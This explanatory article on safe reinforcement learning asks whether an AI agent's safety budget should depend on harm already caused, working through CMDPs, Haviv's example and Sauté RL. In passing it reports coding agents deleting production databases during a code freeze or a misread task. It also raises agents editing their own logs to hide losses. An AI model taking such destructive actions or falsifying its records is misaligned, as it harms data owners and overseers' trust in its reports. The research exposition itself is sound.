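# Should an AI agent's safety limits depend on harms it has already caused?

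## What it means for a limit to depend on past harm

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as steering a car or running commands on a company's servers. These actions can do damage, so designers set safety limits on how much harm, or how much chance of harm, an agent may cause. Some limits depend on past harm, tightening when the agent has already done harm and, in some cases, loosening when it has done less than its allowance. Other limits depend only on what each action may still lead to. Radiation regulators face the same choice between kinds of limit when they decide how much dose a worker may receive, and moral philosophers argue over it in the case of people who take many small risks.

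Most of the technical vocabulary comes from safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures the harm done by one action or in one time step. A cost can be as crude as 1 for entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise.

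The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An agent in a CMDP tries to collect as much reward as it can while a measure of cost stays under a limit. Usually the measure is the average total cost, and Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit B. Without the discount that Tomashevskiy applies to later rewards, the problem is:

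$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T\right] \le B$$

Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps, each r is the reward and each c the cost at the step with that number, and E is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows π. The safety budget B is the total cost, or total risk, that the agent may incur over a stated period. The remaining budget is B minus what the agent has incurred so far.

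An agent can meet a budget of this kind without tracking the harm it has already caused. Altman established, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, sometimes with a random choice between actions. The designer accounts for the budget when computing this policy, before the agent starts. However, the policy does not guarantee that any single run will stay within the budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left as often as it likes, for one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, and it finishes by going right. Under a hard limit of five units of damage, it goes left five times and then right on every run. Under a limit of five units on average, its best policy is to go left with probability 5/6 at each turn.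 The average damage is still five units, but one run in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than five units.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, define a history as the full list of states and actions up to the present, and they call a policy Markov if it depends only on the last state in that list. A safety limit is likewise history-dependent if what it allows an agent to do now changes with costs or risks already incurred, and forward-looking if it depends only on the present situation and what may follow from it.

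A limit that looks back can count either realised harm, which is harm that occurred, or risk taken, which is the chance of harm that the agent accepted, whether or not harm followed. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend without an accident has taken a risk but caused no harm. The two are easy to confuse in practice. In Tomashevskiy's highway-merging simulations, the cost goes up whenever the car comes too close to another vehicle, even if they don't collide, so a budget made of such costs largely counts risks.

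### Fifty maintenance jobs

Suppose an agent maintains a company's databases and has fifty jobs to do. Each job has an independent 2% chance of permanently destroying some records, and each such loss counts as one unit of harm.

Agents have already caused losses like this. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and wiped the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all the backups.

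Four limits that all sound prudent lead to very different amounts of work and of loss:

| Limit on the agent | Jobs it may do | Chance of at least one loss | Average number of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2.5% risk on any one job | 50 | 64% | 1 |
| At most 10% total risk taken | 5 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| At most one realised loss | until the first loss; about 32 on average | 64% | 0.64 |
| At most 10% future risk, recomputed before every job | 50 | 64% | 1 |

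The cap of 2.5% per job is forward-looking. Each job has a 2% chance of going wrong, so every job passes, but the chance that all fifty go well is only 0.98^50, or about 36%. Control engineers know this problem well. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) raises it as an objection to any limit that applies to each moment of a run separately, because such a limit does not ensure that the whole run is safe.

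A stricter cap on the risk of each job would limit the total risk across all jobs. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, calculate how strict it would have to be. To guarantee a probability S of staying safe over N steps by this method, a designer has to require a probability of at least (N − 1)/N + S/N at each step. For 90% safety over fifty jobs, that means 99.8% per job, or a risk of at most 0.2%. None of the agent's jobs would meet that limit, so it would do no maintenance.

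The budget on risk taken allows five jobs with the same guarantee. The agent adds 2% to a running total for each job and stops at 10%, even if nothing has gone wrong. This total slightly overstates the chance of a loss, which is 9.6% after five jobs. Boole's inequality justifies adding the risks, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use it in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to show that limiting summed risk is a cautious substitute for limiting the chance of any failure.

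The budget of one realised loss also depends on past harm, but it only protects the company against a second loss. The first is as likely as it was under the 2.5% cap.

Under the recomputed cap, the agent must have a plan before each job whose chance of loss, from that moment on, is at most 10%. It plans five jobs and then a halt. It does one of them, nothing goes wrong, and it plans again. The risk of the finished job no longer counts, so the new plan also contains five jobs, and the halt stays five jobs away for as long as there is work left. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing can happen to self-driving vehicles that plan several steps ahead, take one step and plan again. Suppose the designer wants at most 10% collision risk over fifty steps, and the vehicle plans five steps at a time. Capping each plan at 1% would be enough if the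 vehicle carried out each plan in full. But it carries out only the first step, and each plan may put its whole 1% into that step, so the total over fifty steps can reach 50%. The paper's remedy is a budget from which the planner subtracts the risk of each step as it takes it, which makes the limit history-dependent.

The last two columns of the table also measure different things. A CMDP with B set at 1 would permit all fifty jobs, because the average number of losses is exactly 1, but an owner who heard "one loss on average" might not realise that the chance of losing something is 64%. With a well-chosen cost function, a limit on the average can imply a limit on the probability, but the two limits are not equivalent, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as different problems.

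### Why the past might matter

There are four reasons to let past harm or past risk affect the limits on an agent's next job. Earlier acts may have changed how much harm the next one does. They are also evidence about the agent. Somebody may have promised to keep the total harm or risk below a certain amount. And the agent may take more care if it could lose its freedom.

Changed circumstances are the easiest to deal with. Suppose the third job destroyed the only backup, making a mistake on the fourth much worse. A forward-looking rule can handle this without any record of the third job, because the missing backup is a fact about the present. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The energy used so far matters, but the battery gauge shows how much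 is left without any history of the trip.

Evidence works in a similar way, by changing beliefs. Planners who cannot observe everything use what Huang and colleagues and others call a belief state, a set of probabilities about how things stand. It sums up all past actions and observations, so planners with the right belief state no longer need the history. Take the database agent again, and suppose its owners think there is a 5% chance that it has a fault which makes it destroy records on 21% of jobs, and a 95% chance that it is sound and does so on 1%. Before it starts, the risk of a job is 2%, as before. After one loss, the chance that it has the fault rises to about 53%, and the risk of the next job to about 11.5%. The forward-looking cap of 2.5% now stops the agent without treating the loss as a debt. Ten jobs without a loss would instead have brought the risk down to about 1.1%.

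Someone who favours forward-looking limits can therefore accept both of these reasons without changing their position. The real dispute is about promised totals and incentives.

In the earlier example, each job carries a known 2% risk. A budget of 10% permits the fifth job and forbids the sixth, although the two are identical, so no description of the job or the databases could explain the difference. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make this point formally for their own method: a rule based only on the present state and action cannot reproduce an exact remaining budget unless the state includes the accumulated cost. An engineer can add the remaining budget to the state, but that number still depends on past costs. Wachi and colleagues prove that, as long as costs are never negative, keeping a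 total under its limit is equivalent to keeping the cost of every step within what remains of the budget. The cap on each step therefore changes with what the agent has already done.

Whether the total should matter is harder to settle, and a critic and a defender of the limit can disagree about it while agreeing on every probability. The critic will say that the agent has already survived the first five risks, so refusing the sixth job because of them is the sunk-cost fallacy. The defender will answer that the owner of the records agreed to a 10% chance of loss over all the work, not a new 10% chance each day.

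According to the argument from incentives, an agent that expects to lose its permissions after causing harm has a reason to be careful beforehand, provided it responds to such prospects at all. But the threat works only if somebody carries it out, even when the next job is no riskier than the last. A rule that considers only the possible consequences of the next job would let the agent continue in those cases.

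Car insurers have long raised prices for drivers who make claims, which gives drivers a reason to hide accidents. *Ex Post Moral Hazard in Automobile Insurance Markets with Experience Rating* (Gong, 2017) estimates from Chinese policy data that drivers leave 24% of accidents unreported. Those accidents account for only about 5% of the money lost, so drivers seem to hide mostly the small ones. In the model in *Ex Post Moral Hazard and Bayesian Learning in Insurance* (Ludkovski and Young, 2023), customers have a reason to hide losses simply because the insurer uses reported losses to update its estimate of their risk. An agent that can edit its own logs would have the same temptation, whether its owners use the logs to punish it or only to learn about it. A budget on risk taken is less vulnerable to this problem because the risk is deducted from the budget before anyone knows how the job turned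 out, though it does need an honest estimate of the risk.

### Three questions about any limit

The first question about a safety limit is whether it caps a total and, if so, what that total measures. Some harms do not call for a cumulative budget. Milosevic and colleagues think such a budget is natural for fuel or total exposure, but not for strain on the joints of a simulated walking body, where a violation is a sign that the current gait is going wrong and does not use anything up.

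Schmid and colleagues contrast a violation the controller can correct, such as a building reaching 26 °C in summer instead of 23 °C, with one it cannot, such as an airliner crash. Tightening the limit after a violation is reasonable for the building, but it comes too late to save records that have been destroyed. A limit on the chance of any failure has a different weakness, because once a run has failed, further failures in that run do not count. The same research group simulated a delivery robot that had to arrive safely with a probability of 60%. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy, because the limit allowed some failures.

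Limits also differ in whether they give credit for restraint, which is extra permission an agent gets later for using less than its allowance earlier. In its simplest form, Tomashevskiy's rule caps the risk of the next step at the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. If the database agent has a risk budget of 10% for fifty jobs, the cap starts at 0.2%, which is too low for the first job, so the agent has to refuse it. After refusing forty-five jobs, it still has the full 10% for the last five. The cap is then 2%, and the agent may do all five, although they are no safer than the ones it refused. Under the forward-looking cap with beliefs about a possible fault, those refusals would earn the agent no extra permission, because jobs it never tried give its owners no evidence of how often it destroys records.

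## Limits on expected harm: Haviv's example

A limit on average harm can restrict an agent that has done no harm and taken no risk. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example of this with only one decision, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through it in detail.

A process starts in state x and ends up in one of three chains, which are groups of states that it can never leave. With probability 1/2, it moves to chain 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to chain 2, where the process earns $10 per step and spends 5% of its time in bad states. Action b leads to chain 3, where it earns $20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states,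 calculated from x, must not exceed 12.5%.

From x, the two plans come out as follows:

$$\text{poorer chain: } 0.5 \times (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.125 \qquad \text{richer chain: } 0.5 \times (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15$$

The agent therefore has to plan to take the poorer chain. It cannot take the richer one even occasionally, because the poorer chain already uses up the whole limit.

Suppose the process has reached y and the agent solves the problem again from there, still with a limit of 12.5%. Chain 1 can no longer be reached, and the higher-reward chain has bad states only 10% of the time and gives twice the reward, so the agent should take it. But if it does this whenever it reaches y, the average time in bad states starting from x is 15%, which exceeds the original limit. The maintenance agent with the recomputed 10% cap kept postponing its halt in the same way.

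### Why Bellman's principle seems to fail

If the fastest route from London to Edinburgh goes through York, then the part after York must be the fastest route from York to Edinburgh. Otherwise a traveller could swap in a faster second half and shorten the whole journey. The mathematician Richard Bellman made this idea into a principle for decisions under uncertainty. The best plan from the start is also the best plan from every state it may lead to. As an equation:

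$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right\}$$

Here V\*(s) is the highest average total reward obtainable from state s, r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the next state. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this equation because it lets a computer solve a long problem one step at a time.

The principle works because the average reward is a weighted sum over the possible random branches. Improving one branch doesn't change the others, so a plan with a branch that can be improved cannot be the best. Under a limit on average harm, the branches are no longer independent, because they share a single allowance of bad states. Switching to the higher-reward chain at y raises the average reward from $5 to $10 per step, but chain 1 already uses most of the allowance.

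Economists and control theorists would say that Haviv's problem lacks time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later point it reaches. Cohen and Elliott (2018) give a test for it in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*. If two plans are identical up to some moment, and from then on one is at least as good as the other whatever has happened, a consistent way of judging plans must also rank that plan at least as high from the start. Haviv's problem fails this test because the richer chain is better from y but not permitted from x.

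Consistency by itself is a weak recommendation, though. Cohen and Elliott point out that an investor who buys shares and can never sell them is consistent, because no later decision remains. An agent locked into its first plan would likewise be consistent and would stay within the 12.5% limit, but at y it would turn down the higher-reward chain because of a danger it had already escaped.

### A tighter limit at the choice point

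Chong and colleagues save Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. They ask why the plan should be optimal at y for the same problem that the agent faced at x. If L is the original limit, p the chance of reaching y, and h the average share of bad states when the process goes elsewhere, their result amounts to a new limit at y of

$$L_y = L + (L - h)\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In Haviv's example, this is 0.125 + (0.125 − 0.20) × 1 = 0.05. With a 5% limit at y, the poorer chain is again the best choice the agent is allowed to make, and the original plan is optimal at both points.

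Chong and colleagues describe the missing 7.5 percentage points as "spent" on the way from x to y. But the maintenance agent used up its budget by doing risky jobs, while this agent has done nothing, so its limit at y is not an ordinary remaining budget. Past harm could not lower the limit anyway, because the limit applies to the long-run share of time in bad states, and a few bad steps at the beginning do not change an average over an endless run. Future harm cannot explain the lower limit either, because chain 1 is no longer reachable. The limit at y therefore depends on harm in a branch that did not happen.

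The limit at y depends on the figure for chain 1, even though changing that figure would change nothing at y, before it or after it. If bad states took up 15% of the time in chain 1 instead of 20%, the limit at y would be 10% and the agent could take the richer chain. If they took up 25%, the limit at y would be zero and even the poorer chain would exceed it.

Chong and colleagues doubt that their repair would satisfy Haviv, since one could argue that a limit should not change with past events. They cite a definition of time consistency by the mathematician Alexander Shapiro, under which decisions should not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible. The repaired plan is optimal at every point, but it breaks Shapiro's rule.

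This objection seems largely right for a safety guarantee. Someone who works next to a machine in state y wants to know how often it will be in a bad state from now on. Whether the machine might have gone into chain 1 doesn't affect that, and it would be odd to offer a guarantee that varied with the outcome of an earlier coin toss.

The situation is different for an owner with a thousand copies of the machine, because both branches occur within the fleet. About 500 copies end up in chain 1, where the harm is real, and the 500 at y have to stay at 5% for the fleet to average 12.5%. The repair makes sense if somebody has promised an average over many runs and will be held to it, but it makes much less sense for a single run.

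### Squander or save

In Haviv's example the limit tightens at the choice point. Chong and colleagues made up a second example, "squander or save", in which it loosens. Somebody plays a lottery and wants at most a 30% chance of going broke before retirement. After a win, the player can squander the money or save it. After a loss, the player can buy a yacht or go without. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give these figures for the example:

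| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment of life | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win and save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose and buy the yacht | 20 | 40% |
| Lose and go without | 10 | 20% |

If the chance of winning, p, is small, buying the yacht after a loss would push the average risk of going broke above 30%. The player therefore plans not to buy it after a loss, which leaves a 20% risk in that case and raises the limit after a win to 0.2 + 0.1/p. That limit is 120% if the chance of winning is 10%, and 1,020% if it is 1%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the limit no longer forbids anything after a win, and the player may squander everything even if going broke is then certain.

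An unlikely branch adds so little to the average that almost anything may happen in it. As Chong and colleagues stress, the winner's extra permission does not depend on being able to afford more. It looks like credit for restraint, but the winner has shown none and is allowed more because the same player would have gone without a yacht after losing.

What a winner may do also depends on exactly what the player would have done after losing. Suppose that the chance of winning is 10% and that the player may decide about the yacht by drawing lots. The best plan is then to buy it after about 64% of losses and to save after a win. Average enjoyment rises from 14 to 17.75, and the risk taken after losses uses up all the slack. The limit after a win falls from 120% to 5%, although a winner faces the same choices and risks as before.

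### Other ways to set the limit

Other remedies lead to different choices in Haviv's example:

| Limit | Agent's choice at y | Overall share of bad states |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% on average from x, adjusted to 5% at y | Poorer chain | 12.5% |
| 12.5% in chains 2 and 3 only | Richer chain | 15% |
| 12.5% on every path the process may take | No policy meets the limit | – |

Adjusting the limit is a general method. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) adds the current limit to the controller's state. The limit may rise in some outcomes and fall in others, as long as the changes average zero. In Haviv's example, the limit of 12.5% becomes 20% in chain 1 and 5% at y. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) also restores consistency by enlarging the state, but its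 controller has to track a whole probability distribution instead of one number per limit.

Carpentier and colleagues tested their method on a simulated dam that sells electricity over twelve periods and must have a 90% chance of finishing with at least 10 units of water. A standard controller, which applies a fixed penalty for missing the target, met this 90% limit when run from the start. When they started it at time 3 with only 5 units in the dam, it reached the target in 83.3% of runs. A controller that included the limit in its state, set to 90% at that point, reached the target in 90.2% of runs but earned about 5% less.

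However, the two controllers behaved almost identically over complete runs. The standard one "gives up" on some runs when the water is low, releasing as much as it can and letting the dam empty. The delivery robot similarly abandoned its delivery to save energy. Carrying the limit along makes giving up consistent with the plan but doesn't prevent it.

Another approach is to change how the limit measures risk. A risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number, such as its average, its worst case, or the average of its worst 5% of outcomes. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, explain that a nested measure, which calculates the risk of each step from the risk of the steps after it, leads to time-consistent plans. Averaging the worst outcomes once over a whole run does not lead to such plans. Most of the common measures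 give a different number when they are nested. In a standard class of measures that depend only on how likely each loss is, only the average and the worst case stay the same.

Switching to a consistent risk measure cannot be enough, because Haviv's limit already uses one, the average. Chow and Pavone acknowledge that a problem with a limit can be inconsistent even when all its risk measures are consistent, and they too carry an adjusted limit forward, which they call the "risk-to-go". They report that under their method the lottery player saves after a win, but their own figures contradict this, and the winner is still allowed to go broke. If the player squanders the money after a win and goes without the yacht after a loss, the average risk is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, which is within the limit, and the average enjoyment is 14, compared with 12 for saving in both cases.

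Chong and colleagues would rather limit only what a decision can affect. Nothing the agent does at y changes the chance of entering chain 1, so they would apply the 12.5% limit only to chains 2 and 3. The agent then chooses the richer chain, whether it plans from x or from y. But bad states take up 15% of the time overall, so an owner who had promised 12.5% would have to withdraw the promise. The rule also needs care when an agent makes several decisions. If an action at x earned a reward but raised the chance of entering chain 1 from 50% to 90%, limits on the other two chains would not discourage it. The designer would have to write a separate limit for that action.

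In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) limit the expected future cost after every history that the agent can reach, and they let the limit vary with the current state. They worry that a limit applied only at the start lets safe runs offset harmful ones. A robot that has just entered a crowded room should be safe from then on, even if its average risk was low when it set out. Under such a rule, a lottery winner facing a 30% limit could not squander the money. In Haviv's example, the designer would still have to allow at least 20% in chain 1, because no action can reduce the harm there.

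This limit covers only future harm, but the best policy may still depend on the past. In one of Gan and Mandal's examples, a process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance and then moves to state 3, where the agent can cause one unit of harm to gain one unit of reward. The limit on future harm is zero at state 1 and one unit at the other two states. An agent that considers only its present state must always refuse the reward, because it may have come from state 1. An agent that remembers its starting point can accept the reward after state 2. No harm has occurred in either case, but the agent must remember starting in state 1 to obey the limit that applied there. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without such memory is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, while their algorithm efficiently computes nearly optimal policies that use the history.

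Haviv preferred a stricter rule, under which the limit must hold with probability one on the path the process takes. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already studied such limits and shown that they often permit different policies from limits on the average. When the limit applies to a long-run average, as it does here, a policy that meets it from the start also meets it from every state it can reach. Harm long past and harm in other branches therefore don't affect what the agent may do.

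No policy in Haviv's example meets a 12.5% limit on every path, because half of all runs end in chain 1 whatever the agent does, and runs there spend 20% of the time in bad states. The algorithm in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) covers processes with several separate chains, like this one, but it works only if some policy can meet the limit. The designer could raise the limit to 20%, but the agent at y could then choose a chain twice as bad as the richer one.

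Limits on every path can also greatly reduce reward, even when some policy meets them. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) gives a case in which the best policy under such a limit earns no reward, while a limit on the average allows a reward of one half. The average limit lets the agent mix a risky action with a safe one, as in the earlier example of going left or right. Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining budget to the state, as many designers of learning agents do, because early steps count towards the total in their fixed-length runs.

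## Learning agents that carry a remaining safety budget

An agent that must keep the total harm it causes under a hard limit on every run needs to know how much of the budget is left. The simplest solution is to add that number to what the agent observes. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this with modern learning algorithms in *Sauté RL* ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). They took the idea from control theory, where engineers had used it for systems whose behaviour they already knew, whereas a learning agent has to find out by trial and error how much harm its actions cause.

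Training consists of many episodes, each of which is one run of the task from start to finish. At the start of an episode, a counter z stands at the full safety budget d. At each step the agent observes the ordinary state, such as a robot's position and speed, together with the counter. It acts and incurs some cost, and the counter changes:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

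Here ℓ is the cost of taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. In the experiments γ is 1, so the counter falls by the cost of each action.

The reward changes as well. Sootla and colleagues write their tasks in terms of costs to be minimised, but in terms of reward their rule is:

$$\tilde r(s_t, z_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

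While the counter is zero or above, the agent earns its normal reward. Once it is negative, the agent loses n at every step. Ideally n would be infinite, but in practice the designer picks a large number.

These two changes turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. The next value of the counter depends only on its present value, the state and the action, so the state and the counter together contain everything the agent needs to know about the past. No separate constraint remains, and Bellman's equation holds again:

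$$V^*(s,z) = \max_a \left\{ \tilde r(s,z,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s',z')\right] \right\}$$

(This version leaves out the discount on later rewards.) In Haviv's example, the equation failed because the random branches shared one allowance. Here each run has its own allowance, so improving one branch takes nothing away from the others. But the limit is stricter, because it applies to every run and not just to the average across runs.

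Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the equation holds for any finite penalty n, and that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. Any policy with a finite total under an infinite penalty stays within the budget with probability one. A finite penalty only approximates this guarantee. The method is easy to use because it changes the simulated environment, not the learning algorithm.

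### Two junctions

Suppose a delivery robot has two junctions ahead. At each one it can take a shortcut through a crowded yard, which earns 5 points, or a detour, which earns 3. The shortcut uses 1 or 2 units of the robot's safety budget with equal probability, and the detour uses none. The robot must never exceed its budget.

At the second junction, the robot should take the shortcut if it has at least 2 units left and the detour otherwise. It can use this rule to choose at the first junction. With 3 units left, the shortcut earns 5 points and leaves either 2 units or 1, so the average total is 5 + ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 9. Starting with the detour would earn a total of 3 + 5 = 8. With 0 units left, the robot has to take both detours and earns 6.

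| Units left | Best choice at the first junction | Average total from there | Best choice at the second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shortcut | 9 | Shortcut |
| 2 | Either | 8 | Shortcut |
| 1 | Detour | 6 | Detour |
| 0 | Detour | 6 | Detour |

The junction and the yard are the same in every row. After taking the first shortcut, a robot that could not see the counter would not know at the second junction whether it had 2 units left or 1. To be sure of staying within the budget, it would have to take the detour, and its total would be 8.

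The size of the penalty also matters in this example. With 1 unit left at the second junction, the shortcut exceeds the budget half the time. If exceeding it brings a one-time penalty of n points, the shortcut is worth 5 − n/2 points on average, compared with 3 for the detour. The robot therefore scores higher on average by taking the shortcut whenever the penalty is below 4 points.

A companion paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), describes a robot that can cross a hazardous area by either of two paths. Both paths keep the robot within its safety budget, but they intersect, and a robot that switches paths at the intersection may exceed the budget. What the robot should do at the intersection therefore depends on which path it took to get there.

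### What Sauté RL achieved

Sootla and colleagues tested their method on simulated pendulums that had to avoid a range of angles, a robot arm with an unsafe region near its target, and small robots driving to a goal beside a large hazard. They added the counter and the penalty to several standard algorithms, including TRPO. They compared these with TRPO with no limit and with several methods that limit average cost. Lagrangian TRPO, one of these methods, gives cost a weight in the objective and adjusts that weight until the average is low enough. Another method limits the average cost of the worst 1% of runs.

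The table gives their training results for one of the driving robots, which had a budget of 20 units per episode:

| Method | Task score | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with no limit | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of runs | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
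| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Lagrangian TRPO kept its average safety cost below the budget of 20, as intended, but a tenth of its runs incurred 52 units or more. Sauté TRPO almost never incurred any cost and scored slightly worse on the task. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods that limit the average, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of the agent with no limit. That agent averaged 16.2, which was already under 20, so those methods had nothing to correct.

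The Sauté figures also show that its failures were rare but not small. If the 99th percentile is 0 and the average is 0.19, all the cost comes from at most 1% of the runs, and those runs must have averaged about 19 units or more. For the other driving robot, the same calculation gives at least 22, which is over the budget.

On the double pendulum, the agents used an average of between 37.6 and 38.4 units of their 40-unit budget, and 95% of runs stayed below 40. When Sootla and colleagues removed the counter but kept the penalty, the agent used much less of the budget and did the task worse, like the robot at the second junction. Removing the counter made little difference on the single pendulum, where all the runs started from nearly the same position, so the agent could roughly tell from the stage of the run how much it had used.

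The counter also helped with limits on the average. In their companion paper, Sootla and colleagues added it to a Lagrangian algorithm on the pendulum task and saw almost no violations of the average limit, while the same algorithm without the counter had trouble converging. An agent with a counter can track its remaining safety budget at every step, rather than learning only at the end of an episode that it has exceeded it.

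### Tracking the total: necessary, sufficient and hard

Sauté RL left open how much an agent loses by ignoring its accumulated cost, and how hard it is to compute the best policy for an agent that takes that cost into account. McMahan and Zhu (2023) answered both questions in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their limit requires the total cost to stay within the budget at every moment, with probability one. They also allow negative costs, such as refuelling a car, so a run could exceed its budget halfway and still finish within it. The limit rules out such runs, because a car that runs out of fuel on the motorway can't reach the filling station at its destination.

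They prove that policies based only on the present state can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in an environment with one state, two actions and two time steps. Taking a policy made for a limit on the average and giving it a smaller budget does not solve the problem. The policy may still exceed the limit by any amount, and a budget small enough to prevent this may make the reward arbitrarily poor.

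McMahan and Zhu show that an agent that sees the state and its total cost so far can always do as well as one that remembers its whole history. Unlike an agent under a limit on average cost, it never has to choose at random.

Finding the best policy under a hard budget is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case. In that problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. An agent faces the same problem if each time step offers one item to take or leave, with the value as its reward and the weight as its cost. With two budgets, such as one for fuel and one for damage, even finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard.

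The amount of computation depends largely on how many different totals the agent might reach. If every cost is a whole number and the budget is 20, the counter has 21 possible values, and the problem is about 21 times as large as it would be without a budget. If costs have many decimal places, the number of possible totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu tested their exact method on random knapsack problems, and problems with 15 steps took about a minute. Rounding the totals let them handle 100 steps in about two seconds, but the agent could then exceed the budget by up to 10%. A designer who can't accept any excess can run the rounding method with a slightly smaller budget.

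That may reduce the reward a lot, because a small change in a hard budget can have a large effect. At the second junction, a robot with 2 units of budget left earns 5 points, while one with 1.99 earns 3.

### After the budget is overspent

Under Sauté RL's reward rule, once the counter is negative, the agent loses n at every step, however much more harm it causes. Costs are never negative, so with no discounting the counter cannot recover before the episode ends. Sootla and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. On the double pendulum, for example, episodes last up to 200 steps and n is 200. An agent that overspends halfway through a full-length episode loses 200 at each of the remaining 100 steps, whatever it does.

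The agent gains nothing from harm at that point either, so it is indifferent. Training gives it no reason to learn what to do after overspending, and its behaviour there could be almost anything. The problem is worse if the agent can end the episode early, as in the driving tasks, where the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. An overspent robot does best to get there as fast as possible, even if the fastest route goes through the hazard, because further harm adds no penalty. This follows from the reward rule, but the experiments did not test for it.

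A designer could fix this by continuing to penalize harm, setting the penalty to n plus some multiple of the harm from each further action. The penalty would depend only on the state, the counter and the action, so Bellman's equation would still hold. The agent would then have a reason to limit the damage even after missing its main target.

Another option is to stop the run as soon as the agent exceeds its safety budget. McMahan and Zhu criticise earlier work that does this, because the agent keeps the reward it has already collected. If the last unsafe action brings enough reward, it is worth taking even though it ends the run. Stopping is also a poor response for a machine that cannot stop safely, such as a car in fast traffic.

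An agent can lose the ability to stay within its budget before its counter reaches zero. Suppose the robot has 2 units left and drives into a street where every way out uses 3. It hasn't exceeded the budget yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A filter that only blocks actions that might break the budget immediately would have let it enter the street. Preventing this requires finding the smallest budget with which the agent can finish from each state, and blocking any action that might leave it with less.

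### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Tomashevskiy's method, the most direct of the newer ones, blocks any action above the cap described earlier (the remaining budget divided by the steps left) and tightens that cap in dense or fast-changing traffic. If every action stays within the cap, the total can't exceed the budget, because no step uses more than its share of what remains. However, the proof assumes that some fallback action always stays below the cap, which is false in a street where every way out exceeds it.

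Tomashevskiy tested the method on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. But the baseline was the same learned driver without any filter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from tracking a budget. A filter with a fixed cap might have prevented many of the same collisions.

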